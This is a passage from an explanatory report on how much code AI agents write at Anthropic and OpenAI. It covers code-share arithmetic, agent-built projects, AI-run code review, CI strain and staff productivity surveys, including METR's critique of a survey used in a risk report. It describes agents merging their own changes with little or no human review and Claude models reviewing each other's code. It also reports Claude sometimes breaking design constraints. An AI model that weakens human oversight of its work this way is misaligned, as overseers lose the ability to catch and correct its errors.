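| Code not credited to Claude, 2024 volume = 1 | Up to 1.6 | Up to 4.5 |
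| AI code share needed if people type as much as in 2024 | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| AI code share needed if they type half as much | 93.8% | 98.9% |

The calculation treats all code from 2024 as human-written. Since AI wrote a few percent of it, the true thresholds are very slightly higher.

At face value, the upper limits would mean that engineers were typing 4.5 times as much code as in 2024, and nearly three times as much as a quarter earlier. But Anthropic states in the same prospectus that engineers now spend less time writing code line by line, so at least one of the figures can't be taken literally.

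The simplest possibility is that the actual shares are well above the minimums Anthropic gave. "More than 80%" is compatible with 87.5%, which would be enough to solve the problem for May. This explanation is less convincing for September, because if the records had shown 98%, Anthropic would probably have told investors "more than 95%".

Lines that the attribution software misses or that other tools generate are a better explanation, and Anthropic has confirmed that both exist. If the hypothetical engineer typed 50 lines a day in the third quarter, these two sources would have to account for the other 400 uncredited lines, or about 9% of all merged code, which is plausible. These lines would also tend to increase with Claude's output, because an agent that builds more software also triggers more of the tools that generate files. That would explain why the remainder grew between the two quarters.

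The units may also differ. If Anthropic counts pull requests or commits, Claude could have written 90% of those and a much larger share of the lines. If Claude's contributions are on average five times as long as people's, 90% of contributions is 97.8% of the lines, which is the share needed for people to be typing as much as in 2024. The November statement about merged code is evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't rule it out for September.

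"Typical" may mean the median engineer, but the calculation should use the average, because the share covers all engineers' lines together. If a few engineers ran very large numbers of agents, the average would be well above the median, and the remainder in May would have been larger than 1.6.

The mismatch in dates doesn't explain the remaining code either. Anthropic's share is for September, while its volume is for the whole third quarter. If the share was rising, it was lower in July and August, which leaves more code unexplained over the quarter.

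The January figures don't raise the same difficulty. If engineers merged 1.67 times as many pull requests as before, and 10% to 30% of them were written without Claude Code, the unassisted ones came to between 0.17 and 0.5 times the old total. This estimate is rough because it applies a share of code to a count of pull requests, but it fits the account of engineers who write less by hand.

Generated files and gaps in attribution probably explain most of the remainder. If so, people at Anthropic typed much less than 10% of the merged lines in September. If they typed no more lines than they did in 2024, their share was at most about 2%. The official share would then understate how much of the text machines produced, even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high number.

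The same arithmetic shows why the share will soon be of little use. If volume doubled from 45 to 90 times the 2024 level and human typing stayed the same, the true share would rise only from 97.8% to 98.9%. Pistillo and colleagues note that such measures have reached their ceiling or soon will. They also consider the link between these measures and research progress uncertain.

### From 8 to 45 in one quarter

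Anthropic reports that the volume of code per engineer was 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter and more than 45 times that level in the third. That is a rise of about 5.6 times in three months, equivalent to doubling every five weeks. The first eightfold increase took more than a year, with an average doubling time of about five months. Anthropic gives a general explanation in the prospectus, that Claude amplifies the work of its engineers, but why the pace changed so sharply can only be guessed at.

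A real surge in agents' work is the most likely reason. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude doubled about once a month on average between January and September, or eightfold per quarter. Given that growth, 5.6 times as much code per engineer isn't surprising. Wilmers and colleagues also report that by August, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time that month.

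The surge may have come as much from changes in how people worked as from better models. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck for agents' output. They estimate, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that Claude sessions spend around 80% of the time waiting for human input. Output can jump without any change in the model if an engineer lets agents approve more of each other's steps or runs ten agents instead of two. Anthropic had already written in June that human code review was becoming a bottleneck, so it had a strong incentive to make such changes. No published figure shows how much they contributed.

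Part of the rise could come from a change in the measure. In June, Anthropic wrote about the lines that the typical engineer merged, and in October about the average volume that engineers contributed. If nine out of ten engineers produced 8 times as much code as in 2024, and the tenth, who runs many agents, produced 378 times as much, the median would be 8 and the average 45. Even with a much smaller gap between engineers, a switch from median to average could still explain some of the rise. However, Anthropic also used the words "on average" for the 8 in its June essay, so the measure may not have changed.

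Anthropic's per-engineer figure could also be too high if the total includes code written by people in other jobs but Anthropic divides it by the number of engineers alone. This mattered little when only engineers could program, but it may matter now that even non-technical employees have Claude agents. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that these employees would need half their working week to read their agents' output.

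A few very large changes could also raise the average, unless Anthropic limits how much each one counts. An agent can convert an entire codebase from one library to another in a few days, altering hundreds of thousands of lines. Such a project might be worthwhile, and a company with cheap agents would do more of them, but the figure could fall in the quarter after they were finished.

These explanations can all be partly true, and Anthropic could do much to tell them apart by publishing the median and average lines merged per engineer for each month of 2026, using one definition throughout. Until it does, "more than 45 times" is good evidence that agents were producing far more code in the summer than in the spring, but poor evidence of how much more Anthropic's engineers got done.

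### OpenAI's figures count users and agent time

OpenAI has published a lot about its staff's use of Codex, but it counts different things. Johnston and colleagues' July 2026 paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, reports that about 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex. This is an adoption rate, the number of people who use a tool divided by the number who could.

The share of employees who use AI tools doesn't limit the share of code that AI writes in either direction. Suppose 98 of a company's 100 employees use Codex, but only 40 of them write code. The other 58 might be recruiters, lawyers and accountants who use it for spreadsheets. AI's share of the code may be 2% if each of the 40 asks Codex one question a week and types everything else, or 99% if they hand every task to agents. A company where only five people used coding agents could also have an AI code share above 90%, if those five ran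 enough of them.

Adoption rates also stop being informative early. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 92% of its technical staff used Codex daily. The later figure of 98% covers all employees, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but neither can rise much. Staff could use Codex a hundred times as much next year and the rate would barely change. The 98% does show that OpenAI's employees, including many outside engineering, find the tool useful enough to try.

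OpenAI's newer measure has more room to grow. As of November 2026, the company's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. This ratio measures intensity of use better than a count of users does, but it still isn't a share of code, because an agent can spend a day watching a training run without writing any code or generate 10,000 lines in an hour.

Ratios of this kind can also become very large without much change in what people do. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours, and they generated 130 billion tokens, the small units of text that models produce. A person reading full time would take 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through them. Including a few such projects in a company's totals would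 make the human share of almost anything look negligible.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a company-wide code share with a stated unit and period. Pistillo and colleagues, who collected public evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic up to November 2026, give a share of merged code for Anthropic and agent workdays for OpenAI. Neither Altman nor Brockman gave a defined share in his remarks. OpenAI's share may well be as high as Anthropic's, given how heavily its staff use Codex, but its published records can't confirm that.

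## Reports from teams whose agents write the code

OpenAI has at least one codebase with a known AI code share, because the team that built it didn't allow anyone to write code by hand. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an internal product that his team started in an empty repository in late August 2025. Codex wrote the application, its tests, the documentation and the scripts that manage the repository. After five months the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. By then the team had grown from three engineers to seven, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product.

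Each engineer merged an average of 3.5 pull requests a day. At that rate, 1,500 pull requests would take one person about 430 working days, or four people five months, which fits a team that grew from three to seven. The repository grew by nearly 700 lines per pull request, or more than 2,300 lines per engineer per working day. Checking that many lines at 400 an hour would take one person almost six hours a day. The million lines include documentation and internal tools, so the product itself is smaller.

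### What the engineers did instead of typing

Codex generated the first files from a few existing templates, but progress was slow at first because it lacked the tools and structure to work towards large goals. The engineers broke each goal into smaller pieces, had Codex build them, and used the finished pieces for harder tasks. When Codex failed, they usually worked out which tool, document or rule was missing and had Codex write it, rather than telling it to try harder.

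For an ordinary change, an engineer described the task in a prompt and Codex opened a pull request. Codex then reviewed its own work, had other agents review it, and revised the code until all the reviewing agents approved it.

People still had to check that the product worked, and this soon became the bottleneck, so the engineers set Codex up to do much of the checking. For each change, Codex could start a separate copy of the application, operate it through a browser, take screenshots, and read the logs and performance data. An engineer could ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure whether it did. Single Codex runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

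The team first put all its instructions to Codex in one large file. The file went out of date quickly and left less room for the task, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The engineers replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that pointed to design documents, plans and records of past decisions. Codex couldn't see the team's chats, so someone had to add any answers settled there to the repository. Automated checks caught missing or outdated documents, and an agent that ran regularly proposed repairs.

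The engineers also imposed a strict architecture early on, a step Lopopolo says teams usually postpone until they have hundreds of engineers. Each part of the product had six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code could depend on other code in only one direction through them. Custom checks, which Codex also wrote, rejected violations, and their error messages included instructions for the agent on fixing the problem. The team set firm rules about such boundaries but let Codex choose how to write the code within them.

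These rules alone didn't keep the code tidy. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". Later the engineers turned their standards into mechanical rules and had background agents look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

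People still decided what to work on, turned users' complaints into requirements for changes, and judged the results. This was enough work that the team more than doubled in size while AI continued to write all of its code.

Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time writing the code by hand would have taken. He doesn't explain how he got this figure, and nobody built the product without agents for comparison. If he means working time, the hand-built version would have needed about 4,300 days of one engineer's work. To write a million lines in that time, an engineer would have to average about 230 lines a day, which is faster than most teams produce finished code. The estimate is easier to believe if people would have written a shorter program. They probably would have, since Codex sometimes rewrote parts of public software libraries that a human team could have installed.

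Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect Codex to take a feature from prompt to merge unless they invest similarly in their repositories. He also doesn't know whether the design of a codebase written by agents will stay coherent over several years.

### Shorter accounts from other teams

Claude Code is the best-known product written largely by its own agents. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *how claude code is built*, the team made about five releases per engineer each day. Engineers often went through ten or more prototypes of a feature, which would be wasteful if a person had to write each one. In October 2026, the team said Claude wrote about 90% of the code, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese trade-press summary. Cherny had said 100% in June, so he was probably rounding up. AI reportedly wrote a similar share of the code for OpenAI's Codex app.

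Other projects have copied existing software. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes a demonstration in which one engineer had Codex rewrite Bazel Diff from the programming language Kotlin into Rust. Bazel Diff decides which parts of a program need rebuilding after a change. Codex worked for about 12 hours, starting from an empty directory. It kept a written plan up to date and set up a "watchdog" agent to check the work against the requirements. The goal was full compatibility with the original, but Nicholson doesn't report how close Codex came.

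In July 2026, agents did the same kind of job on a much larger scale with Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic owns and Claude Code uses. They ported it from the language Zig to Rust, a job of 535,496 lines, in 11 days under one supervising engineer. At nearly 49,000 lines a day, the engineer would have had to read about 80 lines a minute for ten hours a day to see them all, so the port must have depended almost entirely on automated checks.

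Anthropic's most ambitious published case is Scion, its replacement for Git, the standard tool for storing code and tracking changes to it. According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, seven people took five months to build Scion, a code review tool called Antique and about six related systems, and to move the company's shared codebase onto them. All the engineers on the project thought Claude wrote code better than they did. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview rewrote a mostly hand-written program for importing data from Git, and the rewritten program ran four times as fast with a twentieth of the memory.

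The engineers still decided the overall design and trade-offs, and they often had to stop Claude when it broke a central constraint or built something needlessly elaborate. Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026) adds that Claude sometimes ignored an existing tool and wrote slow brute-force code instead.

### Why these projects suited agents

A port has an unusually precise specification because the old program defines what the new one should do. An agent can run both on the same input, compare the results and keep working until they match. OpenAI's Android app for Sora, its video generator, had a similar advantage because an iPhone version already existed. Scion's designers had Git's behaviour to reproduce, and drew on systems Google and Meta had built for very large codebases.

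Strong tests help with smaller changes too. InfoQ's *code with claude* (2026) describes a bot that handles bug reports for Bun. It writes a test for each bug and opens a pull request only if the test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. Reviewers then have good evidence that the bug was real and that the change fixed it. A speaker at the same event named design quality and security review as areas of software engineering where progress was slower, because no test can settle them.

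Engineers starting a new project can also choose tools and technologies that suit the model, which few engineers on a ten-year-old codebase can do. The Claude Code team picked programming tools that Claude already handled well. Lopopolo's team preferred older, widely used technologies for much the same reason.

The teams were also unusual in that most were small and expert, and several worked for the company that makes the agent, often on the agent itself. OpenAI employees can use Codex without limit, and many get new models before the public does, according to a 2026 profile of the company's infrastructure teams in the publication Every. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic, in its account of Scion, acknowledged using far more of its models' output in development than other companies could realistically afford. An equally skilled team elsewhere may therefore be unable to achieve some of these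 results.

One well-documented project can prove that something is possible, and a detailed account such as Lopopolo's can also show how. But it can't show how common such projects are, because companies rarely publish accounts of agents that wasted a team's time. Nor can it show how many people and how much time the work would have taken without agents. The closest thing to a comparison for Scion is in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion*, which describes a similar project at Google that took a larger team more than four years and didn't include code review or code search. Google's task was harder, though, so the difference in time isn't all due to AI.

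### Older, shared code

Much of the code that trains and serves AI models is older than the agents, and many teams depend on it. The only person who knew why an odd-looking line was written may have left. In research code, tests can also pass when the work is wrong. If an agent mixes the training data incorrectly, the run may finish normally and produce a slightly worse model, which researchers may take as evidence against the idea they were testing. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on their own in only 25% of tasks on its model-serving code, which suggests that such code remains difficult for them.

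In the early months of Codex, OpenAI advised its engineers to give it well-defined tasks that would take a person about an hour, or a few hundred lines of code. The engineers used it on existing code to make the same edit across dozens of files, write missing tests and find slow database calls. Someone who knew the system had to choose each task.

Agents have since done larger jobs on existing products. In August 2026, Anthropic's engineers spent two weeks making the claude.ai website and desktop app about three times faster. They merged more than 3,000 changes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). Claude found the delays, wrote the fixes and monitored each release, while people set the goals and approved every change. The team reported no rollbacks and no incidents that affected customers.

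Claude did best in this project when it had a number to improve. Timings varied too much from run to run, so it counted the instructions the processor executed. After each improvement, an automated check blocked any change that raised the count again. The engineers had in effect given an existing product the kind of exact test that a port has from the start. So the age of the code may matter less than whether an agent can tell if it has succeeded.

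Some research infrastructure also gives this kind of clear signal. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a routine upgrade at Anthropic that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little background. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. Anthropic chose the example, so it may be one of the best, and a crash is much easier to recognise than a slightly worse model.

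### Who reviews the code

Nicholson says that by December 2025 Codex reviewed every internal pull request at OpenAI, and that people remain accountable for every line. Human review varies by team. On Lopopolo's team, it is optional, and agents often merge their own pull requests. Every reports that the team behind OpenAI's data analytics agent, which more than 5,000 employees use, is stricter. People there look at every pull request after a Codex bot has checked it, and the largest changes may go through more than a dozen further agents.

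Lopopolo's team also merges changes with few mandatory checks and corrects mistakes afterwards. He argues that waiting is worse than fixing mistakes when agents produce far more than people can examine, but admits that the policy would be irresponsible on a slower project. The policy is also easier to justify for an internal product than for a system that every other team relies on.

The Claude Code team decides how many people must approve a change based on how risky it is. According to Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts (merged changes that someone has to undo) or incidents. Several Claude agents first search each change for bugs, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate automated review covers security. A classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) then assigns the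 change a risk level, as @IT describes.

| Risk | Typical changes | Human approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that the team can switch off | 0 |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | 1 |
| High | The riskiest code | 2 |

A second classifier can still require human review of a low-risk change. In June, Cherny had said a person approved every pull request, so either the rule changed over the summer or he was simplifying. The team wants most pull requests to involve no more than one person, who may be the author, so AI does all of the independent review for many changes.

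Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes looser rules for the company as a whole. Every pull request has a named human owner, and every change needs approval before it merges, though the approver doesn't have to be a person.

The Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, and the proportion it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The lower proportion is encouraging, but doubling the pull requests while cutting the proportion by 40% would still increase the number of reverts by a fifth. The team can also switch off a faulty feature without reverting the code, so some mistakes may not be counted as reverts. Partly for this reason, it tracks incidents separately. A flat incident rate would be better evidence that the reviews work.

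Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai and reported in its June essay that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, which suggests that the reviewer is a useful addition to those checks. The result doesn't show that the reviewer could replace them, because the test included no bugs that people had caught.

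At Anthropic, versions of Claude usually both write the code and do the automated reviews, so they may all miss the same problems. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, makes this criticism of the Claude Code team's process, which he otherwise considers good. His own records include 51 cases in which another model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and in 29 of them the second model found a serious bug. These are one programmer's records, and he may have used a second model mainly when he was worried about a change. Another review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs, so the records don't prove that a different model is necessary. Anthropic could test this cheaply by having another company's model review a random sample of merged changes.

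Automated review can also take up a lot of agents' time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that the reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. On this team, every finding blocks the merge until someone fixes it or explains why it can stay. Each fix adds new code for the reviewer to examine, which could explain the number of rounds.

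According to InfoQ, the team accepts that nobody has a complete mental model of the codebase. This is often true of large human-written systems too, but each part usually has at least one person who wrote it and remembers why. Code review used to spread that knowledge to a second person. The team loses this benefit on low-risk changes, which no one else has to read, even if the automated reviewer finds every bug.

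### Strain on tests and on the people in charge

The systems that test all this code have struggled to keep up. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reported that the company's continuous integration jobs had increased 25-fold in six months. This strained the service that chooses which tests to run for each change, so that a small edit doesn't set off every test in the codebase. Engineers patched the service three times before finding a lasting solution.

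The number of merged changes also rose steeply. Anthropic (2026) gives an average of about 2,500 a day in May and more than 30,000 a day "as of September", but the September figure appears to describe the busiest day rather than an average one. The company's chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. A typical day in early September therefore had about seven times as many merges as in May, rather than the twelve times implied by comparing the peak with May's average.

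Staff also moved from pull requests to change requests in Antique between late May and mid-July. If the new requests are smaller, the number of merges would rise without any extra work. But merges more than doubled again between mid-July and early September, when nearly all of them already went through Antique. This later increase makes it less likely that a few very large changes caused the summer's jump in code per engineer.

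At the end of July, the chart shows merges falling below 1,000 a day in a period labelled "Quiet week". If staff were on holiday, the fall suggests that Anthropic's agents merge very little without people to direct them. But a temporary stop on merging would look the same, and the chart alone doesn't show which was the cause.

The number of merges greatly understates the load on the infrastructure. Anthropic's test systems fetch a copy of the code about 25 million times a day, more than 800 times for each change merged on the busiest day. Thousands of changes arrive in parallel, so the company can no longer put them all through a single queue. It now relies more on tests that run after a merge and before release, and Claude repairs the conflicts that result, according to @IT. More faults can therefore enter the shared codebase, though the tests should catch many before they reach customers.

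Claude also responds first when the test system breaks down. *Claude on call* reports a median of 14 minutes from the start of an incident to Claude's first analysis. Claude's most common remedy is a pull request, which the engineer on duty reviews, merges and deploys. One evening, about 44 tests for a new service had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning and said it was safe to switch off. A colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

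More capacity for testing and merging code may only bring in more code. Anthropic describes the demand for merging code as "practically infinite" and says that output rises each time it removes a bottleneck. Venkat Venkataramani, who runs OpenAI's applied infrastructure, told Every that a larger testing system would let in a hundred times more code without making it safer. He wants several separate filters, starting with instructions that shape the code as Codex writes it.

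Pull requests to OpenAI's data platform team increased five- to tenfold in a year, and many now come from people who aren't engineers. Some of them build programs on Flink, a system for processing continuous streams of data, without knowing how Flink works. Reliability has suffered, with data arriving late and dashboards failing to load. When something breaks, the person who submitted the code often can't help, and Emma Tang, who leads the team, told Every that "nobody owns it anymore except us."

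Tang's engineers have responded by writing instructions for Codex, building a bot to answer routine questions and teaching colleagues how to make their tools reliable. They also want agents with their team's expertise to review changes before they merge. The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", so whoever merges a change is responsible for it afterwards. That rule works when the owner is an engineer who can repair the code or direct an agent to do so. If someone in sales merges a Flink job, the rule makes them responsible for it, but Tang's team will still have to fix it.

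## Surveys of staff at AI developers

AI developers choose which teams to write about, so accounts of projects like Scion can't show how a typical employee works with AI. Surveys reach more people, and Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times since 2025. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code.

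### What staff reported in August 2025

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. One in seven said Claude more than doubled their output. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old.

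The averages are less exact than they look, because respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* picked bands, such as 40% to 60%, instead of entering numbers. The top band for productivity was anything over 100%. Anthropic must have given each band a value before averaging, so someone who believed their output had grown tenfold probably counted the same as someone who believed theirs had slightly more than doubled. Of the eight possible answers on productivity, six described a gain, one described no change and one described a loss.

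The respondents weren't a random sample. About half answered posts in internal Slack channels, and the rest were among 207 people Anthropic messaged directly, 31% of whom replied. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to respond, as Anthropic acknowledges. The answers weren't anonymous either. The first question on the form was the respondent's name, so employees might have hesitated to say that their employer's main product slows them down.

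Anthropic considers the 50% gain roughly consistent with the 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer, but the two figures have different baselines. The survey compares work with Claude to work without it, and staff said they had a 20% gain a year earlier. By their own account, they were therefore getting only 25% more done than a year before (1.5 ÷ 1.2). Merged pull requests rose by more than twice as much, although Anthropic doesn't date the period of that rise. One possible reason for the gap is that staff don't regard every extra pull request as extra progress.

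Respondents said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done, including interactive dashboards, documentation and experiments too tedious to run by hand. If Claude was involved in 59% of all their work, about 16% of everything they did was new work of this kind. Excluding it, their output rose by about 26%, roughly half the headline gain. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages and treats a share of work as a share of output. The new work can still be valuable. On the pretraining team, building new features made up 55% of Claude Code use, and much of that was running extra experiments.

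### Heavy use, little full delegation

People at a company where AI writes most of the code can still fully delegate very little of their work. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks in a week, and Claude writes 90% of the lines in each. The engineer accepts two of the results without checking them. For the other eight, the engineer explains the goal, reads the code, finds a mistake and has Claude fix it. Claude's share of the code is 90%, but the engineer has fully delegated only 20% of the tasks. Explaining and reading add no lines, so the share of code written by AI doesn't measure them. That share can even rise with more supervision if the engineer has Claude make all the corrections.

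Staff told Anthropic that they mostly kept high-level planning for themselves, along with decisions that depended on "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. They gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. One engineer didn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes, and another found it quicker to do a job than to explain everything the team knew about its codebase. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only someone with experience would have noticed.

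The answers on delegation are hard to interpret precisely. Anthropic's questionnaire didn't define "fully delegate", so some people may have taken it to mean no checking, while others may have allowed for a quick look. The lowest band was 0% to 20%, so people who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as those who could delegate nearly a fifth of their work.

Judging by the transcripts, staff were already delegating more work to Claude. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from an average of about 10 to 21. The number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks became somewhat harder. The share of sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%. Models have improved a lot since then, and the amount of work that staff can fully delegate has probably grown, so the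 2025 survey answers aren't directly comparable with the code share for September 2026.

Most respondents reported spending slightly less time on the kinds of tasks they used Claude for, but some reported spending much more because they had to clean up its code or work to understand code they hadn't written. One said Claude let them persist with problems they would previously have given up on, which takes longer but may be worth it.

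### Larger estimates in later surveys

Staff have since reported much bigger gains. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included heavy Claude users' own estimates of their uplift, or how many times more they achieve with AI than without it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median estimate was that AI increased their output about fourfold.

| Date | Respondents | Self-reported output (without AI = 1) |
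| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 (mean) |
| November 2025 | Heavy users of Claude | 2 (median), more than 3 (mean) |
| March 2026 | 130 staff | About 4 (median) |

Better models probably explain much of the increase, but the figures in the table aren't directly comparable. The November respondents were heavy users, and the August figure is a mean of answers chosen from bands, which gave respondents no way to report a gain of 300%. As with code per engineer, a few very large answers can also raise the mean well above the median, which probably explains the gap between the two November figures.

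In an April 2026 survey, 27% of staff said Claude had made them more productive, and another 20% said their job had shifted from doing tasks to managing several copies of Claude, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Staff were probably describing changes in their own words, so 27% would be the proportion who happened to mention productivity. It would be strange if only 27% had become more productive, because the median respondent to the March poll had claimed a fourfold gain.

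### METR's criticism of the model-use survey

Anthropic also surveys researchers for its system cards and risk reports, and asks them, among other things, whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Mistakes matter more in these surveys than in a study of working life, because Anthropic uses the answers as evidence about how dangerous its models are.

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised how Anthropic had used such a survey in its February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Claude model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR, which had access to some unpublished material for its review, concluded that the survey results Anthropic cited gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

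METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. Coarse options are a particular problem for a question about replacing someone. A researcher who thinks a model is years away from doing a junior colleague's job and one who thinks it needs another month of work might both answer "no", although the second view is far more alarming. The small sample also makes each answer count for a lot, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

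Anthropic's argument would have had a gap even if the answers about replacement were accurate. METR pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also add to the risk. If ten researchers each work three times as fast with a model that can't replace any of them, the company may still progress faster than it assumed in its safety plans.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, for reasons outside the report, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a major field. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. For future surveys, it recommended more respondents, finer answer options and different framing, along with other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

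METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to cover the changes. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a separate defence of the survey. The criticisms are convincing and would apply to many of Anthropic's other surveys, including the one from August 2025.

### How fast people feel and how fast they are

METR also based its doubts on its own earlier research into how well people judge how AI affects their speed. In a trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on codebases they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by about 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the tasks for which they could use AI.

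The trial is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers. It remains a good reason to distrust self-reports, because people who had just done the work were wrong even about whether AI had helped or hindered them. Anthropic noted in its 2025 study that AI had done badly in the trial where developers relied on a lot of unwritten knowledge about a large codebase, and that its own staff avoided delegating in those conditions. That could explain why AI really did help the staff, but it gives no reason to think they estimated their gains accurately.

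METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes follow-up data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up materially. But some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, so the true effect was probably larger than the raw data showed.

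Many developers now also run several agents at once, so the time each task takes has become a poor measure of their output. Someone who finishes a task in 30 minutes by hand completes two an hour. With four agents working in parallel, each task might take an hour, but the same person completes four in that time. A trial that timed each task would find that AI halved this developer's speed, even though their output doubled. METR now considers this trial design unreliable for these reasons.

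An alternative to surveys is to estimate time savings from records of what agents did. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher collected a month of Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's own technical staff. A language model then estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for the same tasks without AI. This method avoids asking people how much faster they think they work, but it probably overstates the gain. Transcripts leave out work done without AI, and a person who does half of their work four times as fast finishes all of it only 1.6 times as fast. Staff also tend to work on what they're best at, so they would have needed less time without AI than the model assumed. The researcher had only 34 known task times to check the model's estimates against.

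An October 2026 study by Wilmers and colleagues found that people's output rose as they adopted AI tools. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the study compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't during the period studied. Engineers chose whether to adopt, however, and those with more ambitious projects may have had more reason to. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* notes that the researchers acknowledge this. The researchers also found no difference between human and agent code in several signs of later correction or deletion, although these signs don't cover every aspect of quality.

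Output per person rose in other jobs as well. Between December 2025 and May 2026, commits per engineer rose 5.1-fold, contracts processed per legal employee 3.1-fold, deals closed per salesperson 1.7-fold, and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold. The smallest increases were in output that is hardest to split into smaller units, such as hires, whereas an engineer can split one commit into three. Sales and recruiting also depend on other people's decisions and on demand for Anthropic's products, so these figures don't directly measure how much engineers gained.

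Engineers' own estimates of their gains from AI may be more conservative than estimates based on their commit counts. Commits rose fivefold from December 2025, when staff already relied heavily on Claude, so the increase over working without AI would be larger still. The median estimate in the March poll was about fourfold. The different dates may explain some of the gap, as may responses from staff in other jobs if the poll included them, but people may also have recognised that many of their commits weren't worth much.

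None of this gives a reliable figure for the gain. Self-reports were far too high in METR's first trial, and the measurements in its second were probably too low. Anthropic's staff very likely get more done with Claude than without it, and more than they did in 2025. Surveying them can't establish whether the typical gain in March 2026 was twofold or fourfold.

### Where people's effort now goes

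People can probably judge how they spend their working day better than how much faster they've become. In 2025, one Anthropic engineer estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of their job. By April 2026, according to Inc. Russia, an engineer was comparing the job to looking after children who each come with a question and want an equal share of attention.

For the October study, Wilmers and colleagues could check such impressions against calendars, internal messages, hiring decisions and data on AI use. They also drew on surveys and 17 interviews. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems, which they call "meta-work", rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, as reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Time in meetings rose by 20% per employee over the year, and by 16% among technical staff.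 Employees repeatedly said that agreeing on things in person was essential.

According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, the study's finding that Claude spends about 80% of its time waiting for human input covers only interactive sessions, not agents that run without a person directing them. The figure supports the researchers' view that human attention is the bottleneck, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic would work five times as fast if Claude never had to wait. While one session waits, its user may be answering another, and the answer Claude is waiting for may be a correction that saves hours of wasted work.

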